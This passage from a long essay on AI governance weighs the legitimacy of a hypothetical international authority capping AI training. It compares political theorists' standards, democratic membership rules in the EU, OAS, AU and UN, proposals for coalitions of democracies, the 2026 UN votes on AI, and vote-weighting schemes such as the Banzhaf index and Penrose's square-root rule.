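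She measures an institution's power by how many issues it decides, how important those issues are to people's lives, whether its rules apply directly or only after states enact them, and what effects they have in practice, including unintended ones. She uses these criteria to distinguish three levels of power. Institutions at every level must produce comparative benefits and be open to outside critics, conditions she takes from Buchanan and Keohane. Institutions with more power must also meet additional requirements.

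| Level of power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (International Telecommunication Union) | Does not violate them | Democratic states continue to consent | None required |
| Medium | Makes an active effort to ensure that its rules don't undermine them | Affected people can contest its decisions, for example in a court | It consults those affected |
| High (European Union) | Protects them, even where members fail to | Democratic states and their citizens have representatives in it | Individuals and states have rights to take part |

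The AI authority would belong at the high level, because it would decide an important issue and have direct power. It formally resembles a medium-level institution, since members have to enact its cap as domestic law. But Scherz judges institutions by the power they actually have, and treats a rule as direct if a state has no realistic option but to comply, as when a country would lose its chips for disobeying. The authority would also decide on licences for individual firms and send inspectors into their buildings.

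At that level she thinks the best arrangement is a voluntary association of democratic states. She leaves open what should happen when an institution is very powerful and has both democratic and undemocratic members, as would probably be true of an effective AI authority. Her scheme also doesn't settle how to weigh the different kinds of power against each other, so someone who saw the cap as a narrow technical rule could place the authority a level lower and hold it to a much weaker standard. Negotiators could weaken the authority so that it faced an easier standard, but it might then be too weak to stop a dangerous training run.

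### Erman and Furendal on AI governance

In "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal objected that people often judge AI governance only by its outcomes. Good outcomes matter, but governance can produce them without being legitimate. In their view, legitimacy also requires a democratic minimum, meaning that the people concerned have some opportunity to help shape the rules as equals, if only through bodies they have authorized.

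They distinguished governance of AI, in which people regulate the technology, from governance by AI, in which AI systems make public decisions or help to make them. They concluded that much of the existing global governance of AI lacked properties required for legitimacy, and that giving certain kinds of political decision to AI systems would worsen the problem. At the time, much of that governance consisted of ethical guidelines from companies, expert groups and international organizations. The Paris Declaration, which companies signed alongside governments, raises a similar concern.

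Erman and Furendal's standard makes it hard to dismiss procedure as optional. It also sets a condition that no treaty can meet for people whose governments exclude them from politics. If an authority without the democratic minimum were the only thing preventing a catastrophe, Erman and Furendal could consistently call it illegitimate and still support keeping it, because they treat legitimacy as one important property of good governance among others. Buchanan and Keohane would count preventing the catastrophe towards the authority's legitimacy.

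### The model treaty under each standard

The standards can be compared using two hypothetical versions of the model treaty with identical rules. Every major democracy, including the United States, has ratified the democratic version, but no autocracy has. The wider version has the same members plus China and the other autocracies with large data centres.

| Standard | Democratic version | Wider version | Deciding premise |
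|---|---|---|---|
| State consent | Legitimate for its members | Legitimate for all of them | Any government in control can consent |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Doubtful, because training could move to China | Probably legitimate if outsiders can scrutinize it | Benefits count towards legitimacy |
| Christiano | Legitimate as far as the bargaining over chips was fair | Less legitimate, because China's people had no representative | Consent must come from representative states |
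| Pettit | Fails as drafted, but better controls on the council and a right to leave could repair it | Fails for people in China even with those repairs | People must share control of the power over them |
| Scherz | Fails as drafted, but a court and representatives for citizens could repair it | Unsettled | High power calls for democratic members |
| Erman and Furendal | Partly legitimate, since members' citizens take part through elections | Fails for people in China | People must be able to take part as equals |

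Adding China strengthens the cap's claim to legitimacy under Buchanan and Keohane's standard and weakens it under those of Christiano, Pettit, and Erman and Furendal. Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives China's signature no weight as consent, but a cap that covers both leading AI powers is far more likely to work and so passes their test of comparative benefit more easily. Under Christiano's standard, the cap's success does not make up for giving a vote on Toronto's cap to a Chinese delegate whom no electorate can remove.

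This premise causes the difference, as two changes to the facts confirm. If democracies could prevent every large training run in China by controlling chip exports, the democratic version would work nearly as well as the wider one, and Buchanan and Keohane would have little reason to prefer the wider one. If China held free elections, the objection about representation would disappear, and the wider version would do at least as well as the democratic one under every standard. As things stand, choosing between the two versions means deciding whether protecting people from a danger can make up for giving them no say.

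The verdict on the wider version under Buchanan and Keohane's standard is also less certain than it looks. If China let inspectors in but punished anyone who published their findings, or if the council licensed state laboratories that private ones could not match, the authority would start to fall short on openness and integrity. Its benefits might outweigh those failures for a while. A researcher in Hangzhou would then have a reason to respect the cap that did not depend on the Chinese government's consent, but that reason would weaken if the authority stopped making people safer.

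Some changes to the treaty's text would improve its legitimacy under several standards at once. It could require the authority to publish its reasons for refusing licences, let firms and affected groups appeal to an independent tribunal, and apply the same rules to governments' own laboratories. It could also require members to ratify it again every ten years, which would make democratic consent ongoing and give each country a way out. Renewal has a drawback that the other changes don't, because a government that expected its rival to leave in year ten would have a reason to start preparing for a large training run in year eight.

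## Making democracy a condition of membership

An AI authority made up of democracies would need one rule for deciding which governments may join and another for members that stop being democratic. Several international organizations already have such rules, which they can apply when deciding whether to admit a state, suspend a member's vote or seat, or expel a member. The table compares these rules with those of the United Nations, which does not require its members to be democracies.

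| Organization | To join | To suspend | To expel |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (EU) | European states that respect democracy and other listed values, if every member agrees | A member can lose its votes if all the others find a serious and persistent breach of those values | No procedure |
| Council of Europe | European states that accept the rule of law and human rights | Ministers can suspend a state that seriously violates those principles | Ministers can expel it on the same ground |
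| Organization of American States (OAS) | Independent American states | Two thirds of members can suspend a state after the overthrow of its elected government | No procedure |
| African Union (AU) | African states | Governments that took power unconstitutionally may not take part | No procedure |
| United Nations | Peace-loving states able and willing to carry out the Charter | Only after Security Council enforcement action, and on the Council's recommendation | For persistent violations of the Charter, on the Council's recommendation |

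### Europe before and after admission

The EU has the most influence over a state while that state is still trying to join under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union. In 1997 Slovakia was the only former communist applicant that failed the EU's political conditions, because Vladimír Mečiar's government had mistreated the opposition and defied the constitutional court. Mečiar lost power after an election the next year, and Slovakia joined in 2004.

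Once a state is a member, the EU has to rely on Article 7, which requires unanimity to find a breach, so one friendly government can protect another. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to block a finding against the other. The Polish case closed in 2024 without a suspension, and seven years into the Hungarian case the other governments had only held hearings. By then V-Dem had long classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy. Withholding money was easier because it didn't require unanimity, and in December 2022 the other governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds.

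The Council of Europe, a separate body that includes the European Court of Human Rights, admitted Russia in 1996. Lawyers working for its parliamentary assembly had reported two years earlier that Russia's legal system did not meet its standards, but supporters hoped that membership would improve it. Russians went on to win thousands of cases at the court while their elections became steadily less free. The Council's ministers suspended Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, the day after the invasion began, and expelled it on 16 March 2022, one day after Russia announced that it was leaving. Six months later the European Convention on Human Rights stopped applying to Russia, so Russians could no longer complain to the court about new abuses. Similarly, if an AI authority expelled a member, its inspectors would lose their right to enter that country's data centres.

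### Suspension after coups

The OAS has reacted to coups much more readily than to gradual democratic decline. When soldiers put Honduras's president, Manuel Zelaya, on a plane to Costa Rica in June 2009, the other members suspended Honduras within a week and without a dissenting vote. Zelaya never regained the presidency. The new rulers stayed until a scheduled election produced a successor, and the OAS readmitted the country in 2011. In Venezuela, the elected government dismantled the opposition's powers over several years. A 2018 resolution that could have led to the country's suspension got 19 votes, while suspension itself would have needed 24.

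The African Union has the strictest rule on paper. Article 25(4) of its democracy charter, in force since 2012, bars people who carried out a coup from standing in the election that restores constitutional order.

At the start of 2026, the African Union (AU) had seven countries under suspension: Mali, Sudan, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. It readmitted Guinea in January, which left six. In February it reaffirmed the suspension of Sudan, in force since October 2021, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In July the head of the AU's Commission flew to Mali to try to end what El Assal (2026), in *Mahmoud Ali Youssouf au Mali pour une mission de la dernière chance*, described as a total deadlock with the authorities there. The AU had suspended Guinea-Bissau two days after a coup on 26 November 2025, pending the return of constitutional order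 (allAfrica's *AU Suspends Guinea-Bissau From All Activities After Military Coup d'État*). A year later the country's rulers postponed the election from 6 December 2026 to 26 November 2028. The AU protested and asked for a timetable with "clear and verifiable milestones" (Xinhua's *AU urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider elections extension*, 2026).

Guinea's case shows that a junta can regain its place in the African Union (AU) by winning an election. Mamady Doumbouya, who led the 2021 coup, won the presidential election of December 2025. *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members* (2026) records the AU Commission's view that the country had "effectively returned to constitutional order". Africanews' *Guinea* (2026) reported that a civil society group called the vote a "charade". Gabon's coup leader had won an election in April 2025, and the AU lifted Gabon's suspension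 the same month. Amani Africa, a research group that follows the AU, warned in *Consideration of the situation in Guinea* that readmitting such countries without dealing with Article 25(4) weakens the AU's own rules against coups. The AU had treated Egypt the same way, and it never suspended Chad after the army installed the dead president's son in 2021.

Even if perfectly enforced, the AU's rule would not cover some undemocratic governments, because it concerns how a government came to power. It would apply to the general who overthrew an elected government and then ratified the model treaty, but not to China, whose ruling party has been in power since 1949.

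### The United Nations and the 1948 opinion

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the UN's judgment, are able and willing to carry them out. In 1947 the Soviet Union refused to support Italy and Finland unless other members also supported Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could make its vote depend on a condition not in Article 4.

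In May 1948 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that members could not require anything beyond the article's five conditions. An applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the obligations, be able to carry them out, and be willing to do so. The Court reasoned that this list would have little legal significance if members could add to it. Four of the dissenting judges thought admission was a political decision, in which members could weigh other considerations as long as they acted in good faith. Later practice was closer to the dissenters' view. In December 1955, 16 states entered together under a bargain much like the one the Soviet Union had wanted.

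Under the opinion, a member cannot lawfully reject an applicant simply because it holds no elections, although disputes over credentials can still keep a government out of its seat. The opinion concerns only the Charter, so the founders of an AI authority could write a democratic test into their own treaty. They would have to do so at the start, because if the treaty were open to every UN member, the same reasoning would count against governments that later tried to apply their own test.

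### Whether the conditions work

In *Democracy from Above* (2005), the political scientist Jon Pevehouse used data from 1950 to 1992 to show that autocracies were more likely to become democracies if they belonged to regional organizations with more democratic members. Pevehouse gave two main reasons. Other members can put pressure on an autocratic government, and membership can reassure army officers and business owners that a new elected government won't take everything from them. But countries already moving towards democracy may seek out such organizations, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

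Pevehouse's finding is partly evidence against strict conditions, though it is often taken as support for them, because an autocracy has to be inside a mostly democratic organization before the other members can influence it in this way. Slovakia's case is better evidence for strict conditions, because the EU used the prospect of membership to influence a country it had not yet admitted.

Daniela Donno found in "Who Is Punished?" (2010) that regional organizations were less likely to take enforcement action against a state that mattered to other members' geopolitical interests. They were also slow to act when it was unclear what had happened, which is common with rigged elections but rare with coups. Reports from international observers made action more likely. China would be about the hardest case for an AI authority because of its geopolitical importance, since any member voting to punish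 it would also have to consider trade and security.

The evidence that anti-coup rules deter coups is mixed. "Combating Coups d'État in Africa, 1950–2014" (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) links a fall in coups to the rules that African governments adopted around 2000. But since August 2020, soldiers have carried out at least ten successful coups on the continent, several in countries whose neighbours were already suspended. The rules may still have stopped some attempts, but they don't stop officers who expect to win an election later and regain their country's seat.

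Suspension can also push states away. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined withdrawals and suspensions across 198 states and 534 organizations over more than a century, and found that states that leave damage their reputations and lose cooperation elsewhere. This gives suspension some force, but a suspended state may be able to join or form another organization. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed their own alliance in 2023 and later left the West African bloc that had sanctioned them. Maria Debre's "Clubs of Autocrats" (2022) followed regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that belonging to organizations with more autocratic members helped rulers survive unrest and dissent, though not military coups. If democracies shut China out of an AI authority, China might found a rival one with its own rules and chip supply.

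Nearly all this evidence comes from states that were much weaker than the organizations judging them. It shows little about how a membership condition would affect a country with leading AI developers, except that the influence would probably be small.

### Coalitions of democracies

After the Security Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and then split over Kosovo and Iraq, several American writers proposed a body that only democracies could join. The best-known plan came in 2006 from the Princeton Project on National Security, led by John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter. Under this plan, a large majority of a new Concert of Democracies could authorize the use of force if the United Nations failed to act, and no member would have a veto. Senator John McCain campaigned for a similar league in the 2008 presidential election.

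Buchanan and Keohane took this idea seriously in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011) before rejecting it. They thought the Security Council was legitimate but that others could try to build something better for cases in which it failed to act. They thought democracies had an advantage in deciding when to intervene because they are more strongly committed to human rights, and because their free press and active civil society make it harder for leaders to act on false information. To guard against abuse, a coalition of democracies could act only after the Council had failed to, and only against massive violations of basic rights. Its members would have to answer objections beforehand and let an independent body examine the results.

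They rejected the coalition mainly because excluded states would not accept it. One of the two had heard Chinese participants attack the Princeton plan at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. China and Russia might see the coalition as a military alliance, refuse to help it, and cooperate less on trade and climate change. The plan also looked one-sided, because members would promise not to use force against each other while claiming a right to use it against everyone else.

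Buchanan and Keohane preferred a narrower arrangement, in which an elected government would sign a contract allowing named democracies to intervene if someone violently overthrew it. A legitimate government could cancel the contract at any time, but the people who had overthrown it could not. Slow democratic decline under an elected leader would not trigger intervention, because it is too hard to say when the decline has gone far enough to justify it. Nine of the Security Council's 15 members could void a contract if the protected government stopped holding fair elections, and they could use scholars' ratings to decide. China and Russia would have votes, but no member would have a veto.

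Part of this scheme would fit the model treaty better than the coalition does. When it joins, each elected government could agree that if it is overthrown, its state will lose its council vote but keep all its duties. The state's own representatives would then have authorized the penalty in advance. If the treaty includes a right to withdraw, it could also reserve that right for elected governments. These clauses would deal with the general who overthrows an elected government but, like the AU's rule, would not affect states that were autocracies when they joined.

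### Amodei's two kinds of coordination

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would coordinate their AI rules, share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, and deny both to adversaries. The coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join.

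Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replied that an engineered disease or a runaway system would not stop at the coalition's borders. The coalition could not inspect laboratories in countries it had excluded, and people expected to follow its rules would have had no part in writing them. Ryan pointed out that the IAEA and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty were designed for rivals as well as friends. Developing countries appear in the June essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor defences against cyberattacks.

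Amodei's September proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was clearer about the role of rivals. Its first step is for AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, "Democratic Coordination", is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. In the third, "Global Coordination", the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to verifying compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described the last step as American coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

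Whether a country is a democracy determines which group its companies belong to, and the closest cooperation happens within the democratic group. This arrangement would not set up an international authority or require China to become a democracy before anyone negotiates with it.

How much that group could do alone depends on its lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's argument that developers in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard doubts that anyone can measure such a lead, and warns that a very large one could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, provoking the conflict the lead was meant to prevent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that there is a lead but thinks it is far too short, because making the risk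 very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. If that is right, a cap that covers only democracies would gain some time but could not achieve the main purpose of the model treaty.

### Designs between exclusion and an equal vote

The model treaty could let any state join if it accepts the cap and the inspectors, but let only representative governments vote on changing the cap. Similarly, an EU state that lost its votes under Article 7 would still have to obey EU rules. But the EU meant that as a temporary penalty for a state that had joined as a democracy. A permanent version would bind people in China to decisions in which even their unelected government had no part. China would probably refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that puts it permanently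 in second place. Salib was writing about AI development, but membership without a vote would also put China in second place.

A milder restriction would let every member vote, but any change to the cap would also need a majority of the representative governments. A bloc of autocracies could not then impose a lower cap on Toronto. China could reasonably ask for the same protection against a bloc of democracies, and with both safeguards the council might rarely be able to change the cap.

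Another option is for democracies to found the authority and admit others later, as in Amodei's June plan. The founders could agree on a text quickly, and states that wanted chips would have a reason to meet the conditions for joining. Admission takes time, however. China negotiated for 15 years, until 2001, to enter the world trade system. The drafters would also have to set the conditions. If these include free elections, China will stay outside for the foreseeable future. If they cover only conduct, such as testing, security and limits on surveillance, an unelected government that meets them gets a vote, and the authority is no longer an association of democracies.

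Separate tracks avoid more of these problems. Democracies could form a close association that has a council, shared standards and a common supply of chips, and make a narrower agreement with China on the cap and inspections. The two sides would change that agreement only by mutual consent, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear arms treaties. Canada and China would therefore have no vote on each other's licences. Each side could still block a change that the other wanted, even if the cap had become outdated.

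Such an agreement would depend on checking what the other side does. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which Landemore (2026) wrote with Audrey Tang, compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player will settle for less if they expect the others to give up. The players need assurance about each other more than they need a ruler, and the essay argues that this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. A third, universal track could run through the United Nations for matters on which rivals can cooperate without giving up much. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested to Stokel-Walker that detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them might be one such matter.

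Separate tracks seem the best of these designs if China must join the treaty soon. They don't authorize the cap on behalf of people in China, but they prevent the Chinese government's lack of authorization from affecting anyone else's rules.

### Who decides which governments are democratic

If democracy is a condition of membership, someone has to decide which states meet it. If members judge each other, they will tend to protect their allies, as Poland and Hungary did for each other. A court would be more independent, but its judges would have to decide whether an election was fair enough. That is hard to do with legal rules alone, and it would make appointments to the court very political.

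The authority could instead adopt a published index such as V-Dem's. This would be quick and hard for any one member to manipulate. But V-Dem could classify borderline countries either way, and the choice of threshold matters even more. Admitting only liberal democracies would now exclude the United States. Even a rule that also admitted electoral democracies would exclude India, whose foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed foreign raters in 2021 as self-appointed custodians of the world.

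Scholars disagree about the ratings too. Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert judgements with facts that need less interpretation, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide democratic decline that the experts reported. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers answered that modern autocrats often weaken democracy in ways that such simple measures miss. Both could be partly right, but a government about to lose its vote because of an expert rating would cite Little and Meng to dispute it.

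A fair test of democracy would at least apply the same published standard to allies and rivals, give a government time to reply, and let it regain its vote by meeting stated conditions. It would also help if the raters came from many regions and no single member paid for most of their work.

Some critics would call any such test a Western device for keeping rivals down. The AU's rules are a good answer to the general charge, since African governments wrote them for themselves. The charge is stronger for AI, because some of the countries that would set the test also control much of the supply of advanced chips and would gain commercially from keeping China out. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China can't be expected to negotiate after being labelled "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Governments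 often negotiate with states they have insulted, as the United States did when it signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But those treaties did not require the Soviet Union to accept an official finding about its system of government, and a narrow agreement with China on training would not need one either.

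## One vote per state, or votes weighted by population or stake

Canada could lose a vote on the cap even if every other member of the authority were a democracy. Which members could outvote it depends on how the council counts votes, and international bodies have done this differently. Early ones required unanimity, according to *lit review of some international organisations*. Technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Commodity organizations started giving members different numbers of votes after the First World War, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank did the same at the end of the Second. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries opposed weighted voting.

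### Rules in use today

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the members present and voting, and important questions, such as admitting a new member, need two thirds. Abstentions don't count as votes. The usual argument for this rule is sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. Supporters argue that a treaty binds Tuvalu as fully as it binds India, so each should have the same say. Equal votes also mean that members don't have to agree on weights. The rule favours small states, and it favours developing countries as a group because they are numerous. Large states accept it partly because most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

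The most powerful states insisted on more than an equal vote in the Security Council, which can make binding decisions. A decision of substance needs nine votes from the 15 members, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. The practical argument for the veto is that the UN could not enforce a decision against one of these states without risking a major war, so it is better not to take the decision. The rule favours the main victors of the Second World War. India has no permanent seat, and neither does any country in Africa or Latin America. Members have discussed reform for decades, and in 2026 the General Assembly decided to put the subject on the agenda of its next session again, according to a United Nations press release.

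At the IMF, votes depend mainly on a member's quota, which also sets how much it pays in and affects how much it can borrow. Members also share a small number of basic votes equally. The quota formula gives half its weight to the size of the economy and the rest to openness, economic variability and reserves. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, Japan and China about 6% each, and India 2.6%. Changes to quotas need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them on its own. When its share was falling in the 1970s, members raised the threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved its veto. Defenders of the system say that countries supplying the money should control how the Fund lends it. Borrowers answer that they have to live with the loan conditions.

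The Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote on laws, uses a double majority for most decisions. At least 55% of member states (15 of 27), containing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. A minority that blocks a law on population grounds must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy, with about 47% of the population, cannot stop a law without a fourth. The double majority prevents a few large states, or many small states with little of the population, from passing laws on their own. It gives the biggest countries more influence than equal votes would, and it makes laws harder to pass than either test alone.

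### The smallest majorities of humanity

By the UN's 2025 population estimates, the 97 least populous of the General Assembly's 193 members, from Tuvalu up to Israel, have about 283 million people, or 3.4% of humanity. Together they could form a simple majority. A two-thirds majority takes 129 states, and the 129 smallest, up to Chile, have about 720 million people, or just under 9% of humanity. The 65 smallest, with less than 1%, could block a two-thirds majority. The seven most populous countries have over half of humanity but only seven votes.

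All these figures assume that every member votes. If some abstain or stay away, an even smaller share could be enough.

Such coalitions are very unlikely, because Eritrea, Liechtenstein and Singapore have little in common apart from their size, and small states often side with a large ally. But one vote per state would give each Tuvaluan about 150,000 times the voting weight of each Indian. The model treaty's council could stop research even in countries that voted against a decision, and a rule that lets states with 3.4% of the world's population do this is hard to defend to everyone else.

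Applying the EU's thresholds to the whole world would solve this problem, but it would let India and China block nearly any proposal with the support of any two other countries. Together they have about 35% of the world's people, almost exactly the share needed to block a proposal.

### The General Assembly's votes on AI in 2026

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint its scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc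 of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian expert on it.

The UN General Assembly could set up its scientific panel on the impact of AI over American objections because the panel only needs 40 experts willing to write reports. Two of them are Americans (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). A cap on AI training, however, needs the cooperation of the countries where the training happens.

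The second vote, in late November, was much closer. The Assembly's Second Committee, in which every member can vote on economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The draft would give the UN a recognized role in hosting intergovernmental talks on how AI can help poorer countries develop, and it excludes military uses. The UN's press release gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. Two Russian outlets, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), put the abstentions at 42. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

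Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them. Among the opponents, the United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies; Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had taken place; and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue.

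The 79 states in favour were 58% of those voting but only 41% of the UN's members. The draft would have failed under every other rule described above. It fell short of a two-thirds majority and of the EU's threshold of 55% of all members, and the United States and United Kingdom could have vetoed it in the Security Council. At the IMF, the United States alone could have blocked it if the decision had required an 85% majority.

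Counting people instead of states could make support for the draft look larger or smaller. Assuming all 27 EU members followed Ireland, they and the opponents EconoTimes identifies total 36 states with about 1.1 billion people. That is 13% of humanity, but these states hold more than half of the votes at the IMF. A count by population would depend mostly on China and India. V-Dem classifies Russia and all four of its co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua) as autocracies, while most of the known opponents are democracies. A sponsor's form of government doesn't make its text wrong, and the draft says that human rights must be respected throughout the life cycle of AI systems. But a vote by North Korea's delegate isn't evidence of what the country's 26 million people think of the draft.

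### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Giving a state more votes doesn't necessarily give it more influence. Suppose a council has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and needs 51 to pass a decision. B has no more influence than C, because A can pass a decision with either of them, and they can't pass one without A.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures how often a member's vote makes the difference. It is calculated from every combination of members that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a combination if the combination would lose without it. Each member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

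| Winning combination | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A has three of the five critical positions, and B and C have one each, so their powers are 60%, 20% and 20%. B's 49 votes give it the same power as C's single vote gives C, because each can form a majority with A but not without A.

Under weighted voting, a state can have a vote that never affects the result. In the first council of the European Economic Community, from 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes.

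The index also measures the power of the veto. In the Security Council, 848 combinations of members can pass a substantive decision. Each permanent member is critical to all of them, while each elected member is critical to only 84. A permanent member therefore has about ten times the power of an elected one (16.7% against 1.7%), although each has one vote.

The main weakness of the Banzhaf index is that it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Canada is more likely to vote with Australia than with North Korea, and a member in the political middle may have more influence than the index indicates. The index is most useful for judging a voting rule before anyone knows what the disputes will be about, and people drafting an AI treaty are roughly in that position.

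### Penrose's square-root rule

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out a version of the same measure in 1946, when the UN was new. He asked how much power each country's delegate should have for every person in the world to have equal influence on the result.

Suppose the voters of each country decide by majority how their delegate will vote, and each voter is as likely to say yes as no, independently of the others. One voter changes the national result only if the rest are evenly split. In a country with *n* voters, the chance of this is about √(2/(πn)), which is about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. So a voter in a country with 100 times as many voters is only about ten times less likely to be decisive.

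A voter can change the council's decision only if their vote is decisive at home and their delegate's vote is decisive in the council. The chance of both is the product of the two probabilities. The first falls with the square root of the number of voters, so the second has to rise with that square root to give voters in every country the same chance of changing the decision. A country with 100 times as many people as another should therefore have ten times the power, and India should have about 61 times the power of Iceland, though it has over 3,600 times as many people.

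Strictly, the rule applies to voting power, not votes. In a large council the two are close if no member dominates and the threshold is well chosen. The Polish researchers Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski calculated that the right threshold for the EU would be about 62%. Poland's government campaigned unsuccessfully for square-root voting there in 2007.

The table shows what share of the votes five countries would have if all UN members joined the authority. The first three rows are calculated from the UN's population estimates, and the last gives the countries' actual shares at the IMF.

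| Rule | India | China | United States | Nigeria | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | 18% | 17% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| IMF votes | 2.6% | 6.1% | 16.5% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Penrose's model of voters as independent coin tosses is unrealistic, because voters in one country read the same news and follow the same parties, so their votes move together. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi compared the theory with election results and found that results in large electorates are not as close as it predicts. If a voter's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, then equal influence requires votes in proportion to population, and square-root weights give people in big countries too little influence. This objection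 is serious, but square-root weights may still be a reasonable compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally.

### What an unelected government's vote should weigh

The other assumption, that citizens can affect how their delegate votes, matters more for an AI treaty. Penrose calculated a citizen's influence by multiplying the delegate's power by the citizen's chance of deciding the delegate's vote. In a country without free elections that chance is roughly zero, so its citizens have no influence on the council however many votes their delegate has. The square-root rule can't be used to set such a government's weight, because no weight would give its people the same influence as citizens of countries with free elections.

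Extra votes would give the ruler more power for ruling more people. The original American constitution similarly increased the power of slave states by counting three fifths of their enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives.

On V-Dem's figures, unelected or unfairly elected governments would hold about three quarters of the votes in a council weighted by population, and about half if each state had one vote. Weighting by population would therefore shift power towards governments that voters can't remove, even though it sounds more democratic. The shift would be much smaller if V-Dem counted India as a democracy.

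There is still a case for weighting China's vote by its full population. The cap will benefit and burden people in China like everyone else, and their government has some reason to care about them, if only because a disaster could bring it down. Canada's delegate has less reason to care about them. But this reasoning supports the weight only as a rough way of getting people's interests considered, not as evidence that they authorized anything.

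Denying an unelected government a vote would probably make it refuse to join, and it can also shift power among the remaining members. Suppose that a general rules B in the three-member council, and the other members take away B's 49 votes. If they then set the threshold at a majority of the remaining 51, A can decide everything alone, and C loses all its power along with B. Giving B a single vote isn't a simple solution either. If the threshold stays at 51, B is exactly as powerful with one vote as it was with 49. If the threshold drops to a majority, A again decides alone. The effect of reducing one member's votes depends on the threshold and everyone else's votes.

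A double majority would work better in a large council. Changing the cap could require support from most member states, and from elected governments that together represent most of the people living under elected governments. China would have one vote in the first count because the rule binds it, and none in the second, where votes represent people and only elected governments can cast them. The second count would represent about 2.2 billion people, about 16% of them in the United States.

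China would want more than this, and its cooperation may be worth the concession. Members could then give it a veto over changes to the cap, as the founders of the UN did in the Security Council. The members could justify the veto by what China's government controls, without pretending that it speaks for 1.4 billion people.

### Intelsat and votes by stake

Some proposals for governing AI would weight each country's vote by what it contributes. The most detailed come from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and are modeled on Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's history.

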